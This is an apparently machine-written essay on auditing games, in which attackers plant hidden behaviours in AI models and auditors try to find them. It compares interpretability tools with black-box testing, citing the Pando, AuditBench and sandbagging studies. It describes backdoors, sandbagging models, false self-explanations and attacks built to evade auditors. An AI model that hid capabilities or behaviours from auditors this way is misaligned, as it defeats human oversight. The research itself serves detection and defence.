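# What an auditor may use: natural data, synthetic inputs and the testing of transparency tools

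## The auditing game and the auditor's inputs

An auditing game tests whether people can detect a hidden problem in an artificial intelligence model. One party, the attacker, deliberately plants a behaviour in a model. Another, the auditor, receives the altered model and tries to describe what is wrong with it. A judge, who knows what the attacker did, scores the description. The judge can therefore tell when the auditor has missed the problem, whereas developers who audit a real model and find nothing cannot tell whether there was anything to find.

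Researchers also use the games more narrowly, to test whether transparency tools work. A transparency tool, also called an interpretability tool, reads or alters a model's internals to explain what the model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes interpretability as an attempt to find out what a model has learned and why it acts as it does, whereas other methods only observe its outputs. But an auditor who has the model can usually observe its outputs too, and may find the planted behaviour that way. Whether a successful audit is evidence that the tools work therefore depends on which inputs the auditor was allowed to give the model.

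### Running a model and looking inside it

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the steps for readers outside the field. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum"). It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. A final step converts the last layer's numbers into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the next token is drawn from that distribution. To produce a sentence, the model repeats this process, adding the latest token to the input each time. In each run, the model can draw only on the text in the prompt and its weights, which were fixed in advance by training.

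An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position. The model produces activations only when it processes an input, and they change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

Some transparency tools read activations and others change them. The logit lens, a simple reading tool, converts the activations at an intermediate layer into tokens as if that layer were the last, which gives a rough picture of the prediction as it forms. Lincroft and colleagues caution that this picture shows what information is present at a layer, which later layers may overwrite or never use. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, the model predicts "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in". The researcher then repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower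 run. If the prediction changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change.

Both techniques start with someone choosing a prompt, and patching needs two prompts and three runs to produce a result. A rule about which inputs an auditor may use therefore also affects which tools the auditor can use and how well they work.

The usual terms for how much of a model an auditor can see come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds everything inside the model, including its weights, activations and gradients (which measure how a small change in a weight or an input would change the output), and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access covers the range between the two, where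 the auditor sees some of the internals, such as output probabilities. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which is access to information about how the developer made the model. This category includes the training data, so an auditor can have full white-box access without seeing any of that data.

Outside auditors mostly get only black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls "typical of most current third-party evaluations". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also reports that developers often let external evaluators query a model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning, but not examine its internals. Casper and colleagues think this access is inadequate. A model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so black-box evaluators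 use rules of thumb to pick relevant ones, and they tend to miss failures that ordinary test sets do not provoke.

That is a reasonable case for giving auditors access to a model's internals, but it does not establish how much better they do with that access, which an auditing game could measure. The access levels also don't determine which inputs an auditor may use. Under these definitions, even a black-box user can design inputs freely, and a particular game's rules might allow an auditor who has all the weights to run the model only on Reddit posts.

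### Olah's version: no error cases

An early form of the game comes from Chris Olah, who in 2019 led Clarity, an interpretability team at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), which he wrote after long exchanges with Olah. He warned that the post gives his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

On this account, Olah mainly wanted interpretability because it would give developers a second chance. Before deploying a model, they could examine it with every available tool, and if it had learned something dangerous, they could discard it and start again. Hubinger added that the plan helps as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools. The plan also needs tools that let developers catch problems reliably, without having to "get lucky", and the Clarity team used the auditing game to judge how close it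 was to having them.

In the auditing game described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, one researcher modifies a neural network. In Hubinger's example, the modified network classifies images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A colleague receives only the modified network and has to work out exactly what was changed, using only interpretability tools and "without looking at error cases". The hope was that tools that succeed against a deliberate opponent would also find faults that nobody planted.

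The trigger, the feature of an input that makes the planted behaviour appear, is a dog paired with a cat. Olah's ban on error cases is important here because one photograph of a dog beside a cat, labelled "rifle", would give the colleague most of the answer without requiring any understanding of the network's internals.

### Hubinger's version: judge, attacker and auditor

In August 2021 Hubinger published a fuller set of rules in a research proposal he had written for Redwood Research, then a new organisation working on AI alignment. He moved the game to language models, partly because he expected them to be closer to advanced AI than anything else researchers could then study. He also hoped eventually to train a language model as the auditor, which would have to write its findings in plain language.

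The judge moves first, writing a specification of how the model should behave and giving it to both other players. Hubinger expected one specification to serve for every round, perhaps as basic as completing text the way an average person on the internet would. A more elaborate one might rule out particular bad outputs, such as statements with a certain bias.

The attacker then produces the target model, which must depart from the specification. The attacker may use any method, such as training a new model, editing the weights of an existing one by hand, or fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on chosen examples). Hubinger thought that training from scratch would usually be too difficult and that most attacks would use the other two methods. The attacker aims for the most serious departure from the specification that the auditor will still miss.

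The auditor receives the target model, including its internals, and has to describe how it departs from the specification. The auditor never gets the attacker's training data, any account of how the attacker made or modified the model, or the original model, if there was one. Each of these would come close to giving away the answer. An auditor with the original model, for instance, could look for the weights that had changed. Training data can be just as revealing. Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game in 2025 in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams found it but relied heavily on samples of the model's training data, and the team without those samples failed.

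Only the auditor works under these limits. The attacker and the judge know exactly what the attack was, what the auditor has done and what the auditor plans to do next. The attacker can therefore design the attack to evade the auditor's methods, which makes the auditor's task much harder than ordinary backdoor detection, where the attacker doesn't necessarily know those methods. According to a reader who heard Hubinger explain the proposal, he meant it as a framework in which a research team would work for years, using the results of each round to develop better tools and better attacks.

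At the end, the judge compares the auditor's description with the actual modification and gives a higher score for catching all of it than for catching only part. The judge could also score the attacker on the size of the break, though Hubinger saw little need for this.

His invented examples show how the scoring would work. In one, the attacker fine-tunes a model on media from one side of the political spectrum, which gives its answers a political slant. The auditor samples text from the model, tries some simple prompts and notices that the model brings up politics more often than it should. The auditor reports that somebody has modified the model to be more political. The report is true but leaves out the slant, so the judge gives it a medium-low score.

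In another example, the attacker fine-tunes a model on false statements about the capitals of countries. The auditor examines the model's key-value memories, parts of the network that some researchers read as a store of facts, and finds that their information about capitals is consistently wrong. The judge gives the auditor a high score. Hubinger would also reward a description that contradicts the attacker's account. In his remaining example, the attacker tries to remove all knowledge of a type of language model but removes only knowledge of the word for it. The auditor describes what is actually missing and scores well, because the mistake was the attacker's.

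In the capitals example, an auditor without the transparency tool could very likely have noticed the same thing by asking the model for the capitals of France, Peru and Japan, and would have earned the same score. The judge scores only the description, not how the auditor arrived at it, so the score doesn't show whether the tool helped.

### False positives

A reader of the proposal pointed out a problem with the specification, which is that no language model completes text exactly as an average person would. Suppose the attacker makes a clever change to what the model can say about neural networks, and the auditor reports that the model does not understand that a paperclip is bigger than a staple (the reader's example). The auditor has found a real departure from the specification, but the attacker didn't cause it. Any model could have millions of such departures.

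Hubinger gave three answers and thought it best to combine them. First, the attacker should plant something larger than any fault the model already had. If auditors keep reporting unrelated oddities, the attacker can take this as a sign that bolder attacks would go undetected. Second, the judge can write a tighter specification, for example by supplying a baseline model as the standard of normal behaviour and letting the auditor sample text from it but not inspect its internals. Third, auditors should keep improving until they can find the behaviours a model would not normally pick up from ordinary web text. Hubinger argued that there is a fact of the matter about which behaviours these are. If every attack consists of fine-tuning, the correct answer is a description of the data the attacker used.

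Each of these options has a drawback. Larger attacks are easier to find by any method, including plain testing. A baseline model lets the auditor compare it with the target, which may reduce how much the auditor needs the tools. Leaving it to the auditor is the most demanding option, and it needs a judge who can tell a good description of the wrong fault from a vague description of the right one.

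Researchers who have since run such exercises have settled the matter through their scoring rules, which differ considerably. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with planted behaviours, lets an automated auditor submit ten guesses and counts the audit as a success if any one of them matches, even if the other nine are wrong.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that penalised false alarms. Sandbagging means deliberately performing poorly on tests to hide a capability. The attackers prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, and could give any of them distracting habits such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. To win outright, the auditors had to assign at least 90 per cent credence to sandbagging for each sandbagger and no more than 50 per cent for each benign model, and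 support every accusation with evidence that the referee found legible. They had 160 person-hours in the first phase of the main game. They accused all three benign models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so they classified one model in five correctly.

The same auditors with the same suspicions would have looked far more competent if the game had contained only sandbagging models. Their verdict on each of the five models was either right or wrong, which made their task easier to score than the one Hubinger set, where an open-ended description could be partly right about several things.

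### What the auditor may run the model on

Hubinger dropped Olah's ban. He thought it fair for the auditor to run the target model, and proposed starting with no restrictions on inputs, which leaves the attacker to find behaviours that testing will not expose. He also wanted the game to resemble a situation in which nobody can produce an input that triggers the bad behaviour, because he expected transparency tools to matter most there. A game with unrestricted inputs resembles that situation only if attackers hide the behaviour well enough, and he was not sure they would.

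In case they were not, he suggested several limits on what the auditor could use: only text that already exists somewhere on the internet; only text from one part of it, such as Reddit; or any synthetic input (one made for the audit) combined with natural data (text that existed beforehand) from a single source. The auditor has the same weights and faces the same planted behaviour under each rule. The rules differ only in what the auditor may run the model on, and the meaning of the auditor's score depends on that difference.

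## When an audit tests the tool and when it does not

An auditor's score is evidence that a transparency tool helped only if researchers also know how the auditor would have done with ordinary testing alone. Ordinary testing means running the target model on inputs and reading its outputs.

### Bypassed and presupposed tools

A successful audit is evidence for a tool only if the auditor was more likely to succeed with it than without it. If ordinary testing exposes the planted behaviour, the auditor would have succeeded anyway, so the success is no evidence for the tool. If the rules forbid testing, any success that isn't a lucky guess is due to the tool, but the audit doesn't show whether testing would have worked just as well. A developer auditing a real model can test it by running it, and so needs to know whether the tool adds anything to ordinary testing.

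Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a recipe-writing model to double the salt in any recipe that contains lentils. The auditor asks the model for 300 dishes from a cookbook and notices that the lentil soup and the lentil salad are far too salty. The auditor then uses a transparency tool that ranks ingredients by their influence on the amount of salt, and lentils rank first. The auditor reports the behaviour and gets full marks. The tool's output was correct, but the auditor already had the answer from the recipes.

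Now suppose the judge forbids the auditor to run the model. The auditor uses a different tool, which searches the weights for unusually strong links between words, and finds a link between lentils and salt. The auditor gets full marks again, this time because of the tool. But anyone could have found the same link in an afternoon by running the model on recipes from a cookbook, and the judge could not learn this under the rules.

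The result would be stronger evidence that the tool helped if the attacker had hidden the behaviour better, for instance by doubling the salt only when someone asks in Portuguese for a lentil dish for exactly eleven people. The cookbook would never reveal that. If an auditor who could run the model on any input still reported it, the tool would be the likely explanation.

This is why Hubinger wanted to start with few restrictions. He wanted transparency tools to "prove their usefulness", and banning testing would mean assuming they were useful. He also expected attacks and audits to be more realistic if the rules let auditors choose any inputs, since auditors would have no reason to do strange things to get around them. Failures would also be informative, since the auditor would have missed the behaviour despite having both testing and the tool available.

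However, if the attacker can't hide the behaviour from ordinary testing, the auditor can find it without the tools, so the game doesn't test them.

Ordinary testing can work very well when the auditor chooses the inputs. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict whether patients would die or lose their independence. They planted one of three kinds of flaw in each of 24 copies, such as a predicted risk that was too low for one group of patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, and could only submit patient details and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on these copies. A script that the researchers wrote with the three kinds of flaw in mind found all 24.

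A transparency tool could have improved that result by three runs at most. These models take only 25 clinical variables as input, so they are much easier to test than a language model, which accepts any text. The auditor also reported many things besides the planted flaws. Of its 1,089 checkable reports, 60 per cent failed a check against the model's average behaviour, though most of those described real but small effects. A tool might have helped sort the serious faults from the trivial ones, but a score that counted only planted flaws would not have measured that benefit.

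### Comparing auditors with and without the tool

Researchers can instead leave the inputs unrestricted and run the audit twice, with and without the tool. The difference between the two scores is the tool's uplift. Both auditors should be equally capable and have the same inputs, so that only the tool differs. This is difficult with people, because someone who has audited a model once already knows the answer, but a language model can start each audit with no memory of the previous one.

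The comparison can rank tools quite differently from an audit that bans testing. Imagine 20 recipe models, each with a different planted behaviour. Ordinary testing finds 14 of the behaviours. Without running the models, Tool A finds 12, of which testing also finds 11, and Tool B finds three, all of which testing misses. Under a ban, Tool A looks four times as good as Tool B. But if an auditor who uses both testing and a tool finds everything that either finds alone, Tool A raises the total from 14 to 15, while Tool B raises it to 17.

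A comparison can also show that a tool does harm, because auditors can waste time on its output or believe it when it is wrong. When other methods are banned, the tool cannot distract the auditor from them, so this kind of harm does not appear.

But a ban can separate a good tool from a useless one when a comparison cannot. If testing alone finds the planted behaviour in all 20 models, every tool has an uplift of zero, including one that could have found all 20 by itself. This matters if researchers want a tool for models that behave well whenever someone tests them, because a tool with no uplift on easily triggered behaviours might be very useful on those models. Success under a ban is only indirect evidence of this, however, since a tool that finds the lentil behaviour without running the model may still miss the one that needs Portuguese and eleven guests.

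*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports something close to both tests on small networks that predict deaths among simulated patients with brain haemorrhages. In one condition, GPT-6 Astra had a network's weights in its prompt but could not run the network or use a program for calculations. It recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, which looks like strong evidence for reading weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it succeeded in four of six runs. In another condition, it had a calculator that could run the network, and it could get predictions but not see the weights. It then recovered the relationship in all six runs at 3,457 weights and all six at 38,401. It scored the same when it also had the weights.

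On this evidence, weights were enough for small networks but weren't needed for larger ones. We can't tell from this comparison whether weights would help on a harder problem, because the auditor without them had no room to improve. The networks also had about 20 numerical or yes/no inputs, which a program can vary one at a time.

Comparing an auditor with and without a tool needs a further control, because the tool also gives the auditor more material to read and cite. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model act as the auditor and write reports on 60 passages of AI policy, sometimes with readouts of how another model had processed the passage. As a kind of placebo, Yoo also supplied the auditor with readouts from a different passage. The auditor cited about ten pieces of evidence per report with the right readouts and nearly as many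 with the wrong ones. With the wrong ones, 39 of the 60 reports were still largely correct but seriously misused the irrelevant evidence.

The auditor could write a correct report because it had the passage itself. Yoo's workshop paper tested only one auditor model, on interpreting a text rather than uncovering a hidden behaviour, so its numbers may not carry over to auditing games. Still, a correct report that cites a tool is weak evidence that the tool helped, even when the citations look convincing.

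Researchers also have to decide what the auditor may do with the tool. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no uplift from three tools that read activations. The study barred its auditor from altering prompts or activations, because the auditor could have obtained the answer directly by doing so.

### Pando and the elicitation confounder

Uplift is hard to interpret if auditors with different tools also get different inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues found that black-box tools had the highest success rates and that white-box tools helped only on some target models. But one of the black-box tools, Petri, could hold many conversations with the target, while the auditor with a sparse autoencoder (described below) got results on a fixed set of 50 prompts. *Pando: a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, a post by one of the benchmark's researchers,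 cites this as a comparison that may suit practical purposes but is not like for like.

Conversely, a tool may appear to help because the procedure around it gets the model to reveal its behaviour in ordinary text. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder. If an auditor can recover the behaviour through black-box interaction, an apparent gain from a white-box tool may only reflect better questioning. The *Pando* benchmark is designed to control both what the auditor can ask and what the model will reveal about itself.

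They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small Google language model, to make yes-or-no decisions. Each copy made one kind of decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Each input described a case in ten named fields, which for a car included the brand, price, horsepower and whether it was new or used.

Each model followed its own hidden decision tree, a set of nested questions about one to four of the ten fields. The rule might be to buy only used cars, or it might involve checking the price, then the mileage, then the colour, with different answers leading to different decisions. The researchers kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95 per cent of test cases.

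The researchers also trained a third of the models to state the real reason after each decision, a third to give no explanation, and a third to give a confident but false explanation that named only fields the rule didn't use. They trained 20 models for each combination of subject, explanation type and number of fields.

The auditor saw ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's answer to each. It had to work out the rule and predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. GPT-5.1 proposed a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it. In some conditions the auditor also received the output of one transparency tool, run on the same ten inputs. Because all auditors saw the same behaviour, the tool could help only through what it extracted from the model's internals.

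The tools included gradient methods, which estimate how much each field affects the balance between "yes" and "no". Relevance patching (RelP) refines this calculation. The logit lens gives a rough reading of the model's prediction at each layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation down into many features. Each feature has a short description, and only a few are active at once. Circuit tracing maps how such features influence one another as the model produces its answer.

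As a black-box alternative, the researchers started the model's reply with its own answer followed by "because" and let the model continue. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the main methods.

| What the auditor had besides the ten pairs | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's continuation after "because" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
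| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanations of itself were true, asking for them helped the auditor more than any tool did. Without a true explanation, gradient methods raised the auditor's score by roughly three to five points over using the ten pairs alone. The other tools gave no reliable gain, and circuit tracing sometimes lowered the score slightly. The 90 per cent confidence intervals extend about two points either side of each average, so small differences in the table mean little.

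The gradient methods identified the right fields better than the accuracy figures suggest. Zhong and colleagues also scored the auditor on which fields it named, penalising wrong and missing fields. Without explanations, RelP raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent. But to predict answers, the auditor also needs to know the rule's cut-off values and how its questions combine. When the rule used four fields, the language-model auditors predicted only 57 to 61 per cent of answers correctly, whatever tool they had.

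They argue that the tools differed because most of them detected what the input was about rather than how the model used it. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in RelP's scores, but less than 2.5 per cent with the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder might correctly show that the model had registered a BMW, but it would do so whether or not the brand affected the decision.

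RelP's advantage also shrank as the auditor saw more inputs. With three examples instead of ten, an auditor using RelP scored about ten points higher than one without a tool in the conditions with no explanation or a false one. A tool's uplift therefore depends partly on the input rule, and a benchmark that allowed only three examples would have made RelP look about twice as useful.

It also depends on the auditor used for comparison. Zhong and colleagues tested a simple program that generated many possible decision trees, discarded those that conflicted with the ten answers, and took a vote among the rest. The program had no access to the model's internals. It scored 77.1 per cent on models without explanations and 78.5 per cent on those with false ones, where it almost matched RelP. The program had an advantage because it considered only decision trees, and a real auditor would not know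 that the rule was one. Even so, some of RelP's uplift came from compensating for the language model's poor use of the ten examples.

### How much a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on the uplift any tool can provide in this kind of test. The proof compares two ideal auditors who each make the best possible use of the information available.

Let Y be the model's yes-or-no answer to a new input X. Let D be the examples the auditor has already seen, V any explanation the model has given, and W the output of the tool. The limit is

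gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information between the tool's output and the answer. It measures how much, on average, the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for an auditor who already knows the examples, the explanation and the new input.

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Suppose the tool provides 0.005 nats of new information about each answer. Half of that is 0.0025, and the square root is 0.05, so the tool can raise accuracy by at most five percentage points. A fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats of uncertainty, so 0.005 nats is very little information, but it still leaves room for a noticeable gain. Guaranteeing a limit half as high, 2.5 points, would require cutting the information to a quarter, 0.00125 nats.

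The proof relies on an ideal auditor always guessing the more likely answer. If "yes" has a probability of 70 per cent, the auditor says "yes" and is right 70 per cent of the time. The tool can improve accuracy only by changing these probabilities, and the average gain can't exceed the average size of the change. Pinsker's inequality limits how far a given amount of information can move a probability, and averaging this limit over all the cases gives the formula. The gain can't be negative, because an ideal auditor can ignore the tool. The results for circuit tracing suggest that real auditors don't always manage this.

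The formula gives an upper limit on how much a tool can help and does not predict how much it will. The limit is loose at the top of the range. At 0.69 nats it allows a gain of 59 percentage points, but an ideal auditor answering yes-or-no questions is right at least half the time without the tool, so the gain can be at most 50.

The formula does, however, make the argument about bypassed tools precise. If the auditor has already run the model on X, or if the model has truthfully stated its whole rule, the answer is no longer uncertain. The conditional information and the largest possible gain are then both zero, no matter how accurate the tool is. A ban on testing removes D and V from the comparison, so the tool's output may then contain a lot of information about the answer, even though an auditor could have obtained all of it by running the model.

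A tool and a set of examples can also be more useful together than the score of either alone suggests. An auditor who learns from the tool that a car's condition affects the decision still doesn't know whether the model prefers new cars or used ones. A few examples would settle that, but they might not have revealed by themselves that the condition mattered. An auditor who isn't allowed to run the model would therefore get little from such a tool.

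### Choosing the inputs

One of an auditor's main skills is choosing what to try next based on what they have just seen. Pando makes its comparison fair by removing that choice and giving its auditor ten random cases, in which nearly everything differs from one car to the next.

An auditor who could choose the inputs would do better to start with one car and change one field at a time, moving numbers from one end of their range to the other. If the rule uses only one field, the answer will change when the auditor reaches that field, which takes at most eleven runs, including the original car. This is a black-box version of gradient methods, which estimate how the answer would respond to a change in each field. The tools that did best in Pando may therefore be the ones that such an auditor would need least.

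A tool could also help more when auditors choose their own inputs. If it pointed to the car's condition, the auditor might know what to test next and save many runs, which can't happen when the inputs are fixed. Zhong and colleagues name adaptive querying as the natural next step, especially for rules with several fields, where random examples often miss important branches. The Pando post mentions a possible move to a fixed budget that auditors could use as they liked. A high score might then reflect a good strategy for choosing prompts and owe little to the tool.

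The planted rules are also much simpler than the behaviours that worry auditors. Pando's auditor knows there is a rule to find and can see all ten fields that might be in it. Each field corresponds to particular words in the input, so its gradients are easy to add up. An auditor looking for a hidden objective in a large model has no such list and may not know whether there is anything to find. A gain of four points in Pando is therefore weak evidence that gradient methods would help in a realistic audit.

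The *Pando* post accordingly puts more trust in the negative results, and recommends the benchmark as a sanity check, because a tool that can't improve on black-box methods under these conditions probably isn't ready for real audits. That seems reasonable, but the negative results also need qualifying. The researchers did not adapt the logit lens, the sparse autoencoders or the circuit tracer to the fine-tuned models. The models may also be partly responsible for the tools' poor results. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) retrained 80 of the models by a different method and found that the logit lens improved most where retraining had best restored the model's general abilities.

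## Natural data and synthetic inputs: where the line runs

Hubinger's proposed limits sort an auditor's inputs into two kinds. Natural data are inputs that existed before the audit and nobody made for it. Synthetic inputs are made for the audit by a person, a program, an optimiser or another model. An old Reddit post is natural data, while even an ordinary question that the auditor types into the model is a synthetic input.

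These definitions don't cover text written during an audit but not for it, such as a recipe that a stranger posts on Reddit. A judge can settle such cases by setting a cut-off date and counting only earlier text as natural. The definitions don't depend on who or what wrote the text, so a web page that a language model wrote last year for a shoe shop is natural data.

### Provenance, distribution and selection

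People may call an input natural because of its provenance, its distribution or its selection. Provenance is where the input came from, in particular whether it existed before the audit. Distribution is whether the model would receive such an input in ordinary use. Selection is who chose the input and what they knew when they chose it. The definitions above use only provenance. The three senses are easy to confuse because many inputs, such as a message drawn at random from a chatbot's old logs, are natural in all of them.

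A synthetic input can resemble ordinary use. An auditor who writes "What is the capital of Peru?" has made a synthetic input, but people ask chatbots such questions every day. Published test questions can also be natural data. The programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, which developers use to compare models, have been online for years, so they are natural data for almost any new audit, but a model that receives one is probably being tested.

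The model's activations can reflect this difference. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool trained to turn an activation into a short English description. Its descriptions of activations from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. On SWE-bench Verified, the descriptions sometimes named the benchmark. The researchers couldn't check independently whether the model had recognised the tests, and the tool often gets details wrong. Still, if a planted behaviour appears only in real use, an auditor with plenty of natural data from the wrong distribution could miss it.

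Selection matters even when an input passes the other two tests. Olah's forbidden photograph of a dog beside a cat could come from anyone's holiday album, and people would give an image classifier such pictures in normal use. The photograph gives away the answer because someone chose it knowing that the model misclassifies it.

Auditors can also choose inputs based on what they have learned themselves. In one of Hubinger's hypothetical examples, the auditor runs the target model on all of Wikipedia and notices suspiciously low accuracy on the page about machine learning. Every page is natural data, but the auditor singles out one page among millions because of how the target behaved on it. An optimiser also searches for inputs that produce a particular response, but it can create new ones.

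### Hard cases

The table applies the three criteria to some inputs that are hard to classify. A choice is "blind" if it used no information about the target model, and "informed" if it did.

| Input | Provenance | Would the model meet it in use? | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Wikipedia page | Natural | Yes, when users paste one in | Blind if drawn at random; informed if an earlier result suggested it |
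| A real user prompt with one word changed | Synthetic | Usually | Informed if the edit tests a suspicion about the target |
| A prompt written by a language model for the audit | Synthetic | Often something close to it | Depends on what the auditor told the writer |
| An image or token string optimised by gradient | Synthetic | No | Informed by the target's own gradients |
| Text that the auditor samples from the target | Synthetic | Partly, since a chatbot rereads its own replies | Informed, since the target's weights produced it |
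| A web page written by AI | Natural if it predates the cut-off | Yes | Same as a Wikipedia page |
| An activation altered in place | No new input, so the prompt keeps its status | The prompt perhaps, the altered state probably not | Informed if results from the target guided the change |

Karvonen and colleagues found that small edits to real prompts can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so a judge has reason not to be lenient even about a prompt with one changed word. The researchers asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, whose two parameters were named max and min. In 26 of 30 responses, the model misstated the range of numbers that the function returns. When they renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake once in 30. In another case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in a prompt turned a light-hearted comedy into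 a story of psychological decline. When the researchers replaced the phrase with "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

Editing a natural prompt is a controlled experiment, so a rule that allows edited prompts as "nearly natural" allows one of the most informative kinds of synthetic input. It seems better to count every edited prompt as synthetic, even if the edit makes no difference.

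A prompt written by a language model is clearly synthetic, but it is less clear whether it was chosen independently of the auditor's theory. Some tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' *AuditBench* had a helper model write varied prompts for the target, and the auditor could give the helper a hint about what to look for. The helper writes blind if it gets no hint, but not if the hint is the auditor's latest theory.

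Whether text sampled from the target counts as natural data depends on its history, which a judge can't determine from the words alone. A paragraph that a user generated with the target last spring and posted on a blog is natural data, but the same paragraph is synthetic if the auditor generates it today.

Altering an activation is the hardest case, because the definitions concern inputs and the auditor has not added one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers took the tool's description of an activation at the end of the first line, replaced the rabbit in it with a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the original activation. With the prompt unchanged, the model followed the edit about half the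 time, most often ending its line with "mouse" or "house".

An auditor restricted to Reddit posts could use this method to imitate a trigger that no Reddit post contains. Some of the altered runs gave odd results, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so it may be that no real prompt would produce the altered state. A rule about inputs doesn't cover these alterations, so a judge who wants to limit them needs a separate rule about interventions.

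### Which inputs the tools need

Hubinger noted that many transparency tools run the model on synthetic inputs as part of their normal operation. A judge who banned all synthetic inputs to stop the auditor from questioning the model would therefore rule out these tools too. His example was feature visualisation, which produces a picture of what some part of an image network responds to. The program starts with an image, often random noise, and runs the network on it. It then uses gradients to work out how to change each pixel so that the chosen part responds more strongly, makes a small change and repeats. After many rounds, the noise may look something like fur or wheels.

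Hubinger wrote that feature visualisation "arguably" requires synthetic data. The network has to process every intermediate image, and none of these images existed before the audit. Hubinger's hesitation still makes sense, because the auditor only wants to see the finished picture and isn't testing the network's answers. If the rules forbid feature visualisation and the auditor fails, that isn't evidence against the method, because the auditor never used it.

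Other tools have different needs.

| Tool | What the auditor has to supply | Is natural data enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights directly | Nothing | No input needed |
| Logit lens, sparse autoencoder, tools that describe activations in words | Any prompt | Yes |
| Gradient methods, circuit tracing | Any prompt, and an output to explain | Yes |
| Activation patching | Two prompts that differ in one respect | Rarely |
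| Steering | Contrasting examples, then any prompt | Sometimes |
| Feature visualisation | A starting point for the optimiser | No |

The tools that only read activations would still work under a ban. In *AuditBench*, the 50 fixed prompts for the sparse autoencoder and two other tools could have been Reddit posts, although the posts might not have activated anything related to the planted behaviour.

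Among the tools that compare prompts, activation patching is the one most limited by a restriction to natural data. The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts differ only in the landmark, so a change in the prediction must come from the landmark. Two sentences from the web about these landmarks will usually also differ in length, wording and subject, so the researcher doesn't know which difference changed the prediction.

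Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations to shift its behaviour. *AuditBench* made one such vector from pairs of honest and dishonest responses. An auditor limited to natural data could average over many honest and dishonest texts from the web. But people lie and tell the truth about different subjects, so the vector might pick up the difference in subject.

Hubinger responds to this problem with a mixed rule that allows any synthetic input but natural data from only one source. Under it, all these tools keep working, and the auditor can't run the model on all of Wikipedia. But the auditor can still type questions into the model, because those are synthetic too.

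### Checking that a text exists on the internet

To apply the internet-only rule, a judge must be able to tell whether a given text is online. Ordinary search engines are poor at this because they look for relevant pages rather than searching every page for an exact string. Researchers who study training data have built better tools. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a system that counts how often any sequence of words occurs in a corpus of trillions of tokens and retrieves the documents that contain it. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to one another in this list, so a computer can find them much as a person finds a word in a dictionary.

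The index for such a system can be several times the size of the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a compressed index that takes up only 44 per cent as much space as the text. The researchers indexed 46 terabytes in about 50 days on one machine, including three early-2025 snapshots of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They estimated that indexing the full archive, which is about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days, or 19 hours on 1,500 machines.

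An exact match shows that a text is online, but a missing match is only weak evidence that it isn't, because even Common Crawl holds only part of the web. The easiest solution is probably to have the auditor supply the evidence. The judge could name a fixed collection, such as one Common Crawl snapshot, and require the auditor to identify the document behind every input, since checking a reference is much easier than searching the internet.

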